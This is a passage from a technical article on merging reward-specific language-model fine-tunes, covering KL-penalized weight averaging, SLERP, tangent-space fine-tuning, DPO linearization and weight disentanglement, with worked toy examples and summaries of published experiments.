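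This argument applies only near the reference model. Suppose there are two possible responses and the model's only weight is the log-odds of the first, to which the reference model gives probability 0.2. Raising the log-odds by 0.2 gives a KL divergence of 0.0035, close to the quadratic estimate of 0.0032. Raising them by 1 gives 0.109, well above the estimate of 0.080. If the first response has reward $r$ and the second has reward zero, then $h=0.6r$ and the optimal policy raises the log-odds by $r/\beta$. The condition $h<\beta$ therefore holds for shifts of up to about 1.7, which would raise the first response's probability from 20% to 57%. RLHF often changes the odds of particular responses by much more than that.

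The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this small case, the optimal log-odds are exactly linear in the reward, so averaging the weight gives the exact optimum at any distance from the reference model. A real network's log-probabilities are not linear in its weights, and far from the reference model the KL term no longer guarantees that averaging works. Shi and colleagues construct networks for which no average of the single-reward models is optimal, even under a KL penalty.

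The closest published argument to this one seems to be in *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026). That paper defines the best merged model as the one with the smallest total squared distance to the models being merged, using the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Finding that model is intractable, so the paper substitutes a local quadratic problem and derives Fisher merging from it. The argument here uses the same kind of approximation, but a rewarded soup needs the model with the highest weighted reward rather than the one closest to the originals. A shared KL penalty connects the two problems.

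### A penalty and a hard limit favour different compromises

The results above assume a fixed $\beta$, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Training then resembles maximizing reward under a limit on divergence more than maximizing reward minus a fixed penalty per unit of divergence. Under such a limit, the plain average is no longer optimal, as the earlier example with a limit on distance showed.

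If the peaks of the two round rewards in that example move out to $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, and the limit of 1 around the reference model at the origin stays the same, the best single-reward models are still $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their average still scores $-6.5$ on each reward, which is less than the $-5.76$ that the allowed model $(0.71,0.71)$ gets.

If training subtracts 2 points per unit of squared distance instead of limiting the distance, the penalized rewards again peak at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the two single-reward models are the same. With the penalty, however, the plain average is the better compromise.

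| Compromise | Score on each reward | Squared distance from the reference | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,0.5)$ | −6.50 | 0.5 | −7.50 |
| $(0.71,0.71)$ | −5.76 | 1 | −7.76 |

The single-reward models alone don't determine the best compromise, which also depends on whether training penalizes distance from the starting model or limits it. Averaging two perpendicular changes of equal size gives a change only 0.71 times as long. This shorter change is desirable under a penalty, because each reward has half the weight and justifies a smaller move, but under a limit it leaves half of the allowed squared distance unused.

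The projection theorem of Auger and colleagues implies that the Pareto set under the limit is the quarter circle from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, and that the best model for preferences $\mu$ is $\mu/\|\mu\|$. Setting $\lambda=\mu$ and stretching each plain average to length 1 therefore recovers the entire set.

The same reasoning applies to a limit on KL divergence near the reference model, where the allowed region is the ellipsoid $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta\le K$. If the rewards are linear, each single-reward model is at $\delta_i=F^{-1}g_i/\beta_i$, where $\beta_i$ is the penalty at which the model uses the whole KL budget. The best compromise is in the direction of $\sum_i\mu_i\beta_i\delta_i$, on the edge of the ellipsoid. A developer therefore has to correct the coefficients, as with unequal penalties, and also the length of the combined displacement.

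### Spherical interpolation

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, corrects the length. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, apply it to task vectors. For two task vectors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ at an angle $\Omega$, the merged model is

$$\theta_0+\frac{\sin\big((1-\lambda)\Omega\big)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1+\frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2 .$$

If the task vectors have equal length, spherical interpolation (SLERP) preserves that length for every $\lambda$. When they are also at a right angle, both multipliers at $\lambda=0.5$ are 0.71, instead of 0.5 as in linear interpolation. In the hard-limit example, this gives $(0.71,0.71)$, and varying $\lambda$ traces the whole quarter circle, so SLERP achieves coverage there, though not quite calibration. For $\mu_2=0.25$, the best coefficient is about 0.20, because the SLERP angle is proportional to $\lambda$ but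 the optimal angle is not proportional to $\mu_2$.

*WARP* reports that separate RLHF runs on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma language model produced task vectors of similar length at angles close to 90 degrees. At such angles, plain averaging shortens the change in weights a lot. Consistent with this, SLERP gave merged models higher rewards than plain averaging did, at a somewhat higher KL divergence, while plain averaging mainly reduced the divergence.

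SLERP's advantage comes partly from taking a longer step. At $\lambda=0.5$ with task vectors of equal length, SLERP is a plain average multiplied by $1/\cos(\Omega/2)$, which is 1.41 at a right angle. The only other difference is that the paper applies SLERP to each layer separately, so layers with different angles get different factors. When the researchers extrapolated both kinds of merged model further from the starting weights, the two performed similarly at low KL divergence, but SLERP was better at high divergence.

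These experiments provide little evidence about conflicting rewards, because nearly all the merged models were trained on the same reward and differed only in the order of the prompts. In the one exception, one of the two models was also trained with a penalty on long responses. Merging them reduced the length bias and improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, the penalty pulled each policy towards a running average of its own past weights. This let the policy drift away from the starting model, so the runs did not share the fixed quadratic penalty that the argument for plain averaging depends on.

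Hamidieh and colleagues needed a similar correction to log-probabilities. They trained some of their policies with GRPO, which in their setup divides each reward by its standard deviation among responses to the same prompt, and others with DPO, which uses only the ranking within each pair. Both methods discard the scale of the reward, so a model trained on a combined reward moves about as far from the reference as a single-reward model does. But the weighted average of the log-ratios $\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is shorter than the individual log-ratios when they have little in common. The researchers therefore multiplied the average by a factor that restores its size. For two unrelated policies with equal weights and log-ratios of equal size, this factor is again 1.41. For whole responses, the correction is the same as using a smaller $\beta$ for the combined reward. With it, the products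 recovered 83% to 100% of the gain in reward achieved by the model trained on the combined reward. Their PPO policies recovered most of the gain without the correction, even though those runs adjusted $\beta$ towards a KL target. An adaptive penalty therefore need not act like a strict limit.

When more than two models are merged by repeated pairwise SLERP, the result depends on the order of merging. *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher--Rao Manifold* (2026) instead finds one average direction on the sphere for all the models, then rescales it to a representative length, such as the mean length of the originals. It describes the shrinking of plain averages as a major way merging fails.

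Both methods measure length and angle in the raw weights, whereas a limit on KL divergence depends on $\delta^\top F\delta$, which can differ greatly. Hamidieh and colleagues found that 20 policies trained on different rewards had nearly perpendicular weight changes, yet their log-ratios varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards. Two nearly perpendicular weight changes may still change the policy in the same way. Their plain average then loses less of its effect than its length suggests, and stretching it by 1.41 could exceed the KL limit. The Fisher–Rao paper suggests using estimates of the Fisher matrix to adjust for this. A developer can instead measure the merged model's KL divergence on sample prompts and scale its weight change until the divergence reaches the limit.

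## Fine-tuning a model that is linear in its weights

Under a KL penalty, the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards averages the log-probabilities of the single-reward policies. Averaging the policies' weights would have the same effect if the network's outputs were linear in its weights. Ordinary networks aren't, but a developer can fine-tune a linear approximation of the network instead.

### The first-order expansion and its kernel

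For a network $f$ with starting weights $\theta_0$, the first-order expansion is

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient with respect to the weights stays fixed at its starting value, so the expansion is linear in the weight change, although it can still be a complicated function of the input $x$. Tangent-space fine-tuning means training $\theta$ in this expansion.

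For a toy network with two weights and output $f(u,v)=uv$, the first-order expansion around the starting weights $(1,1)$ is $u+v-1$. At $(1.2,1.2)$ the expansion gives 1.4, while the network gives 1.44.

Training a linear model of this kind is a form of kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the gradients at the training inputs $x_\nu$, so the trained model has the form

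$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x)=f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_\nu b_\nu\,k(x_\nu,x),\qquad k(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

The function $k$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. For infinitely wide networks, under suitable scaling, the expansion is exact throughout training. When a finite network stays close to its expansion during fine-tuning, researchers call this the linear, lazy or kernel regime.

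### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

Because interpolation coefficients sum to 1, averaging the weights of tangent-space models averages their outputs exactly:

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}\Big(x;\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)=\sum_i\lambda_i f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;\theta_i).$$

For ordinary networks, Ramé and colleagues prove an approximate version, their Lemma 4. Let $\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\theta_1+\lambda\theta_2$ and expand each model's output around $\theta_\lambda$:

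$$f(x;\theta_1)=f(x;\theta_\lambda)+\lambda\,\nabla f(x;\theta_\lambda)^\top(\theta_1-\theta_2)+O(\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2),$$

$$f(x;\theta_2)=f(x;\theta_\lambda)-(1-\lambda)\,\nabla f(x;\theta_\lambda)^\top(\theta_1-\theta_2)+O(\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2).$$

Multiplying the first line by $1-\lambda$ and the second by $\lambda$, then adding them, cancels the gradient terms. The average of the outputs therefore differs from the output of the averaged model by a term of order $\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$. If the reward changes smoothly with the output, the error in the reward is of the same order.

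In the toy network, the models $(1.2,1)$ and $(1,1.2)$ both output 1.2, and their average outputs 1.21. If the models are four times as far apart, at $(1.8,1)$ and $(1,1.8)$, both output 1.8 and their average outputs 1.96. The error grows from 0.01 to 0.16, a factor of 16.

The lemma compares the averaged model with an ensemble of the two models, which may be far from optimal. Its error term is also of the same order as the gain from a good compromise. For quadratic rewards, both shrink with the squared distance between the models, so bringing the models closer together does not by itself make the error negligible relative to the gain. The lemma also does not determine whether interpolation behaves like a product of the policies or like a coin flip between them, because these differ only to second order when the policies are close. Stronger conclusions require assumptions about the training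 objective.

### Squared error on the same inputs

Suppose each reward $i$ supplies a vector of targets $y_i$ for the same training inputs, and each model fits its targets by least squares. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients at those inputs, $\delta=\theta-\theta_0$ the weight change, and $r_i$ the targets minus the starting outputs. The loss for reward $i$ is

$$L_i(\delta)=\|J\delta-r_i\|^2 .$$

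Its Hessian is $2J^\top J$, which depends on the inputs but not the targets. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* to let developers share an approximation of the Hessian instead of their training data.

All the losses have the same curvature, so the earlier result for shared Hessians already implies that interpolation is exact and calibrated. A direct proof takes two lines. Each single-reward solution satisfies $J^\top J\delta_i=J^\top r_i$. Multiplying by $\mu_i$ and adding gives

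$$J^\top J\sum_i\mu_i\delta_i=J^\top\sum_i\mu_ir_i ,$$

which is the condition for minimizing $\sum_i\mu_iL_i$. It is also the condition for fitting the weighted targets $\sum_i\mu_iy_i$, because the two losses differ only by a constant.

For example, suppose a model has one weight and two inputs, with gradients 1 and 2. If the target output changes for the first reward are 1 and 2, the best weight change is $(1\times1+2\times2)/5=1$. If the targets for the second reward are 4 and 3, the best weight change is $(1\times4+2\times3)/5=2$. The averaged targets are 2.5 and 2.5, and their best weight change is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2.

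A large network has more weights than training examples, so many weight changes fit equally well. The average of any such solutions still minimizes the weighted loss, but it may behave differently on new inputs from the model that weighted training finds. Adding the same penalty $\sigma\|\delta\|^2$ to every loss removes this ambiguity. The solution becomes

$$\delta_i=J^\top(JJ^\top+\sigma I)^{-1}r_i ,$$

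which is linear in the targets, so the averaged model equals the model trained on the weighted loss everywhere. The same is true for plain gradient descent from $\theta_0$, even if training stops early, as long as every run uses the same learning rate, batches and number of steps. Adam breaks this equality because it rescales each step by the size of recent gradients.

### Linear logits under a KL penalty

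Language models output probabilities, for which squared error is an unusual loss. Consider instead a policy that chooses a whole response in one step, with logits linear in the weight change:

$$\pi_\delta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\phi(x,y)^\top\delta}.$$

The vector $\phi(x,y)$ is the gradient of the logit at the starting weights, and its entries are the tangent features. Suppose that each reward's optimal policy is representable, meaning that some weight change $\delta_i$ satisfies

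$$\phi(x,y)^\top\delta_i=\frac{R_i(x,y)}{\beta}+c_i(x)$$

for every prompt and response. The term $c_i(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it has no effect on the policy.

Averaging these equations with weights $\mu_i$ shows that $\sum_i\mu_i\delta_i$ changes the logits by $\sum_i\mu_iR_i/\beta$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The resulting policy is exactly the optimal one for the weighted reward, namely the product of the single-reward policies. Interpolation is therefore calibrated, and the averaged models cover the Pareto front of all possible policies, including those the network cannot represent.

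The earlier example of a full answer, a refusal and a careful answer fits this form. Let their features be their scores on the two rewards, $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1.5,1.5)$. With $\beta=0.5$, the single-reward solutions are $\delta_1=(2,0)$ and $\delta_2=(0,2)$. Their average, $(1,1)$, raises the three logits by 2, 2 and 3. The resulting probabilities are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, the same as the product.

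The penalized rewards in this theorem aren't quadratic in the weights, and their Hessians can differ away from the starting point. Interpolation is exact because linear logits match the exponential form of the optimal policy. In a model that generates text token by token, linear next-token logits give only the token-by-token mixture, which can differ from the product over whole responses.

### Different prompts for each reward

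Developers often train helpfulness and harmlessness on different prompts. In the least-squares case, each reward then has its own matrix $J_i$ and its own Hessian $2J_i^\top J_i$. Suppose the first reward in the one-weight example uses only the input with gradient 1 and asks for a change of 1, while the second uses only the input with gradient 2 and asks for a change of 4. The solutions are again 1 and 2, but the best compromise at equal preferences is now

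$$\frac{1\times1+4\times2}{1+4}=1.8 .$$

The second reward counts four times as much as the first because its input is more sensitive to the weight. If the model has only one weight, a different interpolation coefficient corrects this. If it has many, the best compromise is the matrix-weighted average from the theory of unequal curvature, which may not lie on the segment between the fine-tuned weights.

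Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameter to Representation*, solve a small problem of this kind exactly. They take a merged image classifier and fit a linear map that corrects its final-layer features, using least squares and a penalty. If $\hat W_t$ is the best map for task $t$ and $p_t$ is the user's preference for that task, the best compromise is

$$W_p=\Big(\sum_tp_t\hat W_tC_t\Big)\Big(\sum_tp_tC_t\Big)^{-1},$$

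where $C_t$ contains the summed products of the features on that task's images, plus a penalty term. They point out that this reduces to the plain average $\sum_tp_t\hat W_t$ only if all the $C_t$ are identical. Their features have 512 dimensions in one network, so inverting the matrix takes milliseconds. The corresponding matrix for all the weights of a language model would be far too large.

Interpolation remains nearly exact if the prompts differ but are large samples from the same pool, because the averages of $J_i^\top J_i$ are then close. The linear-logit theorem holds whichever prompts training used, as long as each $\delta_i$ reproduces its reward on every prompt. Fitting the reward on the training prompts alone is not enough, since a harmlessness model may then change the logits arbitrarily on helpfulness prompts.

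### Rewards outside the span of the tangent features

A fixed set of tangent features can't represent every reward. When it can't, training finds the best policy within the family $\pi_\delta$. Setting the gradient of the penalized reward to zero gives, for a single prompt,

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\delta}(\phi,\phi)\,\delta=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\delta}(\phi,R).$$

So $\beta\delta$ is the coefficient vector from a linear regression of the reward on the tangent features, with each response weighted by its probability under the trained policy. If the reward is in the span of the features, the regression fits perfectly whatever the response probabilities are. Otherwise the coefficients depend on those probabilities, which differ between the single-reward models even when the prompts are the same.

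Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, equally likely under the reference model, and the model has a single weight whose feature is $-1$, 0 and 1 for these answers. The first reward measures completeness and scores the answers $-2$, 0 and 2. The second measures readability and scores them 0, 2 and 0. Let $\beta=1$. Fine-tuning for completeness gives $\delta_1=2$. Fine-tuning for readability gives $\delta_2=0$, because changing the weight in either direction makes the medium answer less likely.

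With equal preferences, averaging the two models gives $\delta=1$, but the best weight is $\delta=0.75$. The regression on the weighted reward accounts for readability once the policy favors long answers, whereas the readability model stayed at the reference. The average loses only about 0.019 in penalized reward, and here a coefficient of 0.375 on the completeness model recovers the optimum. In a model with several weights, the optimum can lie off the segment between the two models.

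The guarantees for composing imperfectly trained policies still apply. The averaged policy is exactly optimal for the weighted sum of the implicit rewards $\beta\phi^\top\delta_i$, so it loses little if the implicit rewards are close to the real ones. When the penalty is strong, the regressions use almost the same probabilities, so interpolation is also nearly calibrated.

### The logistic loss of DPO

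DPO computes a margin $m$ for each ranked pair of responses, which is $\beta$ times the increase, relative to the reference model, in the log-odds of the preferred response over the other. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) replaces the log-probabilities with their first-order expansions. The margin becomes $\Phi^\top\delta$, where $\Phi$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' gradients, and DPO becomes logistic regression.

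Its Hessian is

$$\sum_n s(m_n)\big(1-s(m_n)\big)\Phi_n\Phi_n^\top,\qquad s(m)=\frac1{1+e^{-m}} .$$

A pair's contribution to the Hessian is multiplied by 0.25 when its margin is 0, by 0.105 when its margin is 2, and by 0.018 when its margin is 4. Because training produces different margins for different rewards, two rewards can have different Hessians even when they rank exactly the same pairs of responses, so the same-inputs theorem no longer applies.

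Interpolation can still be exact with DPO. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer A to B with probability $s(R(A)-R(B))$. If unlimited labels follow this model and the rewards are in the span of the features, DPO learns the optimal KL-penalized policy for each reward. By the linear-logit theorem, averaging the weights then gives the optimum for the weighted reward.

Mixing the two DPO losses gives a different policy from averaging the weights. Suppose A scores 2 points more than B on the first reward and 1 point less on the second. People judging by the first reward choose A 88% of the time, and people judging by the second choose it 27% of the time. When the two rewards count equally, A's average advantage is 0.5, which is also the averaged model's margin. Training on a 50:50 mix of the labels fits the average probability, 57%, and gives a margin of 0.30. An averaged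 model that disagrees with one trained on mixed preference data may therefore be closer to the optimum for the weighted reward.

Some weight change may satisfy every ranking in a finite dataset. The loss then has no minimum, because scaling up that change always reduces it further. Sasaki and Sato apply a known result on logistic regression to show that, under gradient descent, the weight change keeps growing in length while its direction converges to the one with the largest minimum margin.

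The meaning of the average then depends on when training stops. Suppose the two rewards rank a single pair in opposite ways, and each model trains until its margin reaches $T$ in its own favour. The 70:30 average has a margin of $0.4T$, whereas the 70:30 weighted loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(7/3)\approx0.85$. The two agree only if training stops near $T=2.1$. If the rankings don't conflict, weighted training also has a problem, because its limiting direction is the same for every $\mu$ with positive entries. Positive weights on the pairs don't change which direction has the largest minimum margin.

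Real DPO runs show the uneven fitting that this analysis predicts. For samples of 1,000 pairs, Sasaki and Sato added up the strength of each pair's gradient signal over training. After one epoch, the top 10% of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total. After three epochs, their share was 52% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 44% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Sasaki and Sato caution that the linear approximation may not hold throughout DPO training of large models.

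### Tangent-space training of image classifiers

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, introduced tangent-space fine-tuning to make models easier to merge. They worked with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and fine-tuned three versions of its image network on eight classification tasks, including car models, satellite images and handwritten digits. They then multiplied all eight task vectors by one shared coefficient and added them to the starting weights. The table gives the merged models' average percent accuracy across the eight tasks.

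| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Ordinary task vectors in the linear expansion | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Tangent-space fine-tuning | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

Tangent-space fine-tuning improved the merged models by 3.4 to 5.8 percentage points. It also helped when the researchers subtracted a task vector to make a model forget a task. ViT-B/32's accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell to 10.9% with tangent-space fine-tuning, compared with 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, was almost the same with both methods.

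The third row of the table gives the results of inserting the ordinary task vectors into the linear expansion. Accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points after merging, and the expansion was also much less accurate on single tasks. The differences would have been small if ordinary fine-tuning were already in the linear regime. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that CLIP doesn't fine-tune in that regime and that ordinary merging relies partly on nonlinear effects.

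Linearity lowered accuracy on individual tasks, but training in the tangent space removed most of the loss. The paper also reports merged accuracy as a share of single-task accuracy, so dividing merged accuracy by that share gives a rough estimate of single-task accuracy. For ViT-B/32, the estimate is about 93% with ordinary fine-tuning, 90% with tangent-space fine-tuning, and 70% with ordinary task vectors in the expansion. For the other two networks, tangent-space fine-tuning comes within about a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning.

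These experiments show that a developer has to impose linearity, at least for CLIP, and can do so without losing much accuracy. They don't test the two theorems, because every task has its own images and a successful merge has to keep the tasks from interfering.

### How linear the fine-tuning of language models is

Results for language models are more favourable to the linear approximation, but most of them measure something weaker than a soup needs.

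Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that earlier work found kernel behaviour in some fine-tuning runs but not others. They propose encouraging it by penalizing the squared distance from the starting weights. Like the KL penalty, this penalty adds the same curvature to every objective. They tested it on RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) using LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices.

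On a sentiment task, a penalty of strength 10 cut the distance from the starting weights from 2.52 to 0.34 and lowered accuracy only from 91.6% to 91.2%. The gap between the outputs of the ordinary and linearized models fell less sharply, from 2.79 to 2.30. A penalty of 50 reduced the gap to 1.71 but lowered accuracy to 89.3%. The two models train separately and can end at different weights, so the remaining gap may reflect more than the error in the expansion.

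*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order approximation errors between 0.0008 and 0.018, which it calls negligible, for three larger language models (7 to 13 billion parameters) on two tasks. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) found that the first-order expansion predicted changes in the target logits of Qwen3-4B-Instruct well up to a step size of 0.01 but failed at 0.1.

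Two papers study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces a learned reward model with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares the neural tangent kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training. It also finds that RLVR changes models' internal features less than supervised fine-tuning does. It concludes that RLVR operates in the lazy regime, where a linear expansion approximates the trained model well.

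Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, tracked individual weights and token log-probabilities during training. Across 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, linear fits over time typically had an $R^2$ above 0.7 for both. For weights in supervised fine-tuning, $R^2$ was typically about 0.4. They also predicted later models by extending the line through two checkpoints. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark peaked when they extrapolated to about step 900 and declined beyond that.

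An $R^2$ of 0.7 is weak evidence of linearity, since even a straight line fitted to $t^2$ between 0 and 1 has an $R^2$ of 0.94. Wang and colleagues provide more direct support. They broke down the output changes in a representative layer and found that the second-order term was consistently small.

The larger problem is that the output can be linear along each run's path but not between the paths. In the toy network $f(u,v)=uv$, one run moves the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(1.8,1)$ and another moves them from $(1,1)$ to $(1,1.8)$. The output is linear along each run and reaches 1.8 in both, but the averaged weights $(1.4,1.4)$ give 1.96 instead of 1.8. The error comes entirely from the interaction between the two weights.

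*First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) found a similar pattern in trained transformers. First-order predictions of the loss along a gradient typically held up to the largest step size tested, 0.01. Interactions between pairs of tasks often broke down at much smaller steps, which varied by pair. Measurements along a single run can therefore overstate how safely two runs can be averaged. A direct test of a soup would compare the averaged model's logits with the average of the single-reward models' logits on the same text.

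### Preference training in the tangent space

In *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Erdogan (2026) applied DPO to the linear expansion of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Erdogan trained one model on 6,000 pairs ranked for helpfulness and another on 6,000 ranked for verbosity, then merged them and compared the results with ordinary DPO models merged in the same way. The table shows how often each model gave the preferred response in a held-out pair the higher likelihood. The coefficients apply to the helpfulness and verbosity task vectors, in that order.

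| Coefficients | Ordinary DPO: helpfulness | Ordinary DPO: verbosity | Tangent-space DPO: helpfulness | Tangent-space DPO: verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 79.9% | 27.9% | 78.6% | 30.5% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 77.2% | 29.5% | 76.6% | 33.3% |
| 0, 1 | 71.0% | 39.1% | 69.3% | 39.6% |
| 1, 1 | 42.3% | 46.1% | 79.2% | 36.5% |

With 50:50 averaging, the tangent-space models lost 0.6 points of helpfulness and gained 3.8 points of verbosity. Both averages had lower verbosity accuracy than the mean of their endpoints, by 4.0 points for ordinary DPO and 1.7 for tangent-space DPO. This can happen even when logits average exactly, because accuracy counts correct rankings and can change abruptly when a margin crosses zero.

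The methods differed most when Erdogan added the two task vectors at full strength. Helpfulness accuracy fell to 42.3% for ordinary DPO but stayed at 79.2% for tangent-space DPO. Linearity seems to have made large combinations of task vectors much more predictable. But verbosity accuracy stayed below 50% in every row of the table, so neither method learned that preference well.

Erdogan also scored generated responses with a reward model and reports a better front for tangent-space DPO. Those scores are hard to rely on because the ordinary helpfulness model, with the same coefficients and learning rates, has a helpfulness score of 31.5 in one part of the results and 50.5 in another. The baseline trained on both datasets used only one mixture of them, so the experiment also can't show whether the averages match weighted training across preferences.

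Tangent-space training took about 3.5 hours per objective on one GPU, compared with 2.5 for ordinary DPO. Generation is also slower, because each step needs the product of the gradients and the weight change. Erdogan's implementation also could not reuse earlier computations, as language models normally do. The merged weights have to be used in the linear expansion, because loading them into the ordinary network would bring back the nonlinear terms that tangent-space training was meant to remove.

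## Weight disentanglement and overlapping prompts

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues got better merged image classifiers from tangent-space fine-tuning, but they attribute the success of merging to a separate property, weight disentanglement. They argue that task vectors combine well when each one changes the network only on its own task's inputs. Later papers on merging have adopted this explanation. It covers why task vectors can be added, but not why averaging them would give good compromises, so it doesn't explain why interpolation should recover a Pareto front.

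### The definition

Let $\tau_t$ be the task vector of task $t$ and $D_t$ the set of inputs that belong to the task. A network is weight-disentangled if, for every choice of coefficients $\alpha_t$ in some range,

$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_i\tau_i)&\text{if }x\in D_i,\\ f(x;\theta_0)&\text{if }x\text{ is in no }D_t.\end{cases}$$

If one task vector is for recognizing cars and another is for reading digits, weight disentanglement requires the combined model to behave on car photos exactly as it would with only the car vector, and on digits as it would with only the digit vector. On all other inputs, it must behave like the starting model.

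Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues state this for tasks whose inputs do not overlap. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, give the same definition without that condition, and this difference matters a great deal.

The definition concerns only how outputs change, not whether they are any good. A network whose task vectors are all zero is perfectly disentangled.

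### Measuring disentanglement

For two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compare the combined model with the models that have only one edit. Let $f_t$ be the network after adding only $\alpha_t\tau_t$ to the starting weights, and let $f_{\text{both}}$ be the network after adding both scaled task vectors. The disentanglement error is

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_t}\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(f_t(x),\,f_{\text{both}}(x)\big)\big].$$

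For classifiers, the distance is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree, so the error ranges from 0 to 2. It covers only the two tasks' inputs, so it doesn't measure whether the model has changed on other inputs.

For an ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32, the error was small near the starting weights and grew when both coefficients exceeded 1. The linear expansion of the same network, with the same task vectors, had a low error over a much wider range of coefficients. It also kept more of its single-task accuracy after eight task vectors were added (81.9%, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary network), although its absolute accuracy was lower.

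The measured error depends on the choice of distance. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) left out the classification head and measured the KL divergence between the networks' internal representations. With this measure, the error stayed fairly small even for coefficients above 1, and they conclude that the classification heads limit how well merging works.

### Linear models that are not disentangled

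Write $J(x)$ for the gradient of the output at the starting weights. In a model that is linear in its weights, adding $\alpha_j\tau_j$ changes the output on $x$ by $\alpha_jJ(x)^\top\tau_j$. The model is therefore disentangled only if

$$J(x)^\top\tau_j=0\quad\text{for every input }x\text{ of every other task},$$

which is Lemma 1 of Liu and colleagues. Each task vector has to be orthogonal to the gradients on the other tasks' inputs, and linearity does not ensure this.

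Suppose a linear model has two weights, and each task has one input. The gradient is $(1,0)$ on the first task's input and $(1,1)$ on the second's. Fine-tuning to raise the first output by 1 gives $\tau_1=(1,0)$, which also raises the second output by 1, so the model is linear but not disentangled. If the second gradient were $(0,1)$, the second output would not change. A network with weights $u$ and $v$ that outputs $u^2$ on one task's inputs and $v^2$ on the other's is disentangled but not linear.

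Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained the linear expansion of a randomly initialized ViT-B/32 on each of their eight tasks, and it reached 27.8% accuracy on average. Adding the task vectors gave 3.8%, no better than the untrained network's 5.3%. The model was exactly linear throughout, so linearity alone does not produce disentanglement. They conclude that disentanglement emerges during pre-training.

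"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" also examines the neural tangent kernel as a possible source of weight disentanglement. If the kernel is zero between the inputs of two tasks, gradient descent on one task cannot change the linear model's output on the other. In a pre-trained ViT-B/32 trained on aerial scenes, the kernel's eigenfunctions, the patterns that combine to form its predictions, were much stronger on aerial scenes than on photos of cars.

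### Two rewards on the same prompt

Now let the two tasks be helpfulness and harmlessness, and suppose people judge both on the same prompt $x$. The prompt then belongs to $D_1$ and to $D_2$, so the definition requires

$$f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)=f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1)=f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_2\tau_2)$$

for all coefficients. Setting $\alpha_2=0$ in the last equality gives

$$f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1)=f(x;\theta_0).$$

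The helpfulness vector therefore cannot change the output on $x$ at any strength. Setting $\alpha_1=0$ shows the same for the harmlessness vector. So a network can be disentangled on shared prompts only if fine-tuning did not change its outputs on them.

Two policies' inputs still overlap even if each partly written response counts as a separate input. The policies soon generate different text, so their later inputs differ, but both generate the first token from the same prompt, and that token can determine whether the model answers or refuses.

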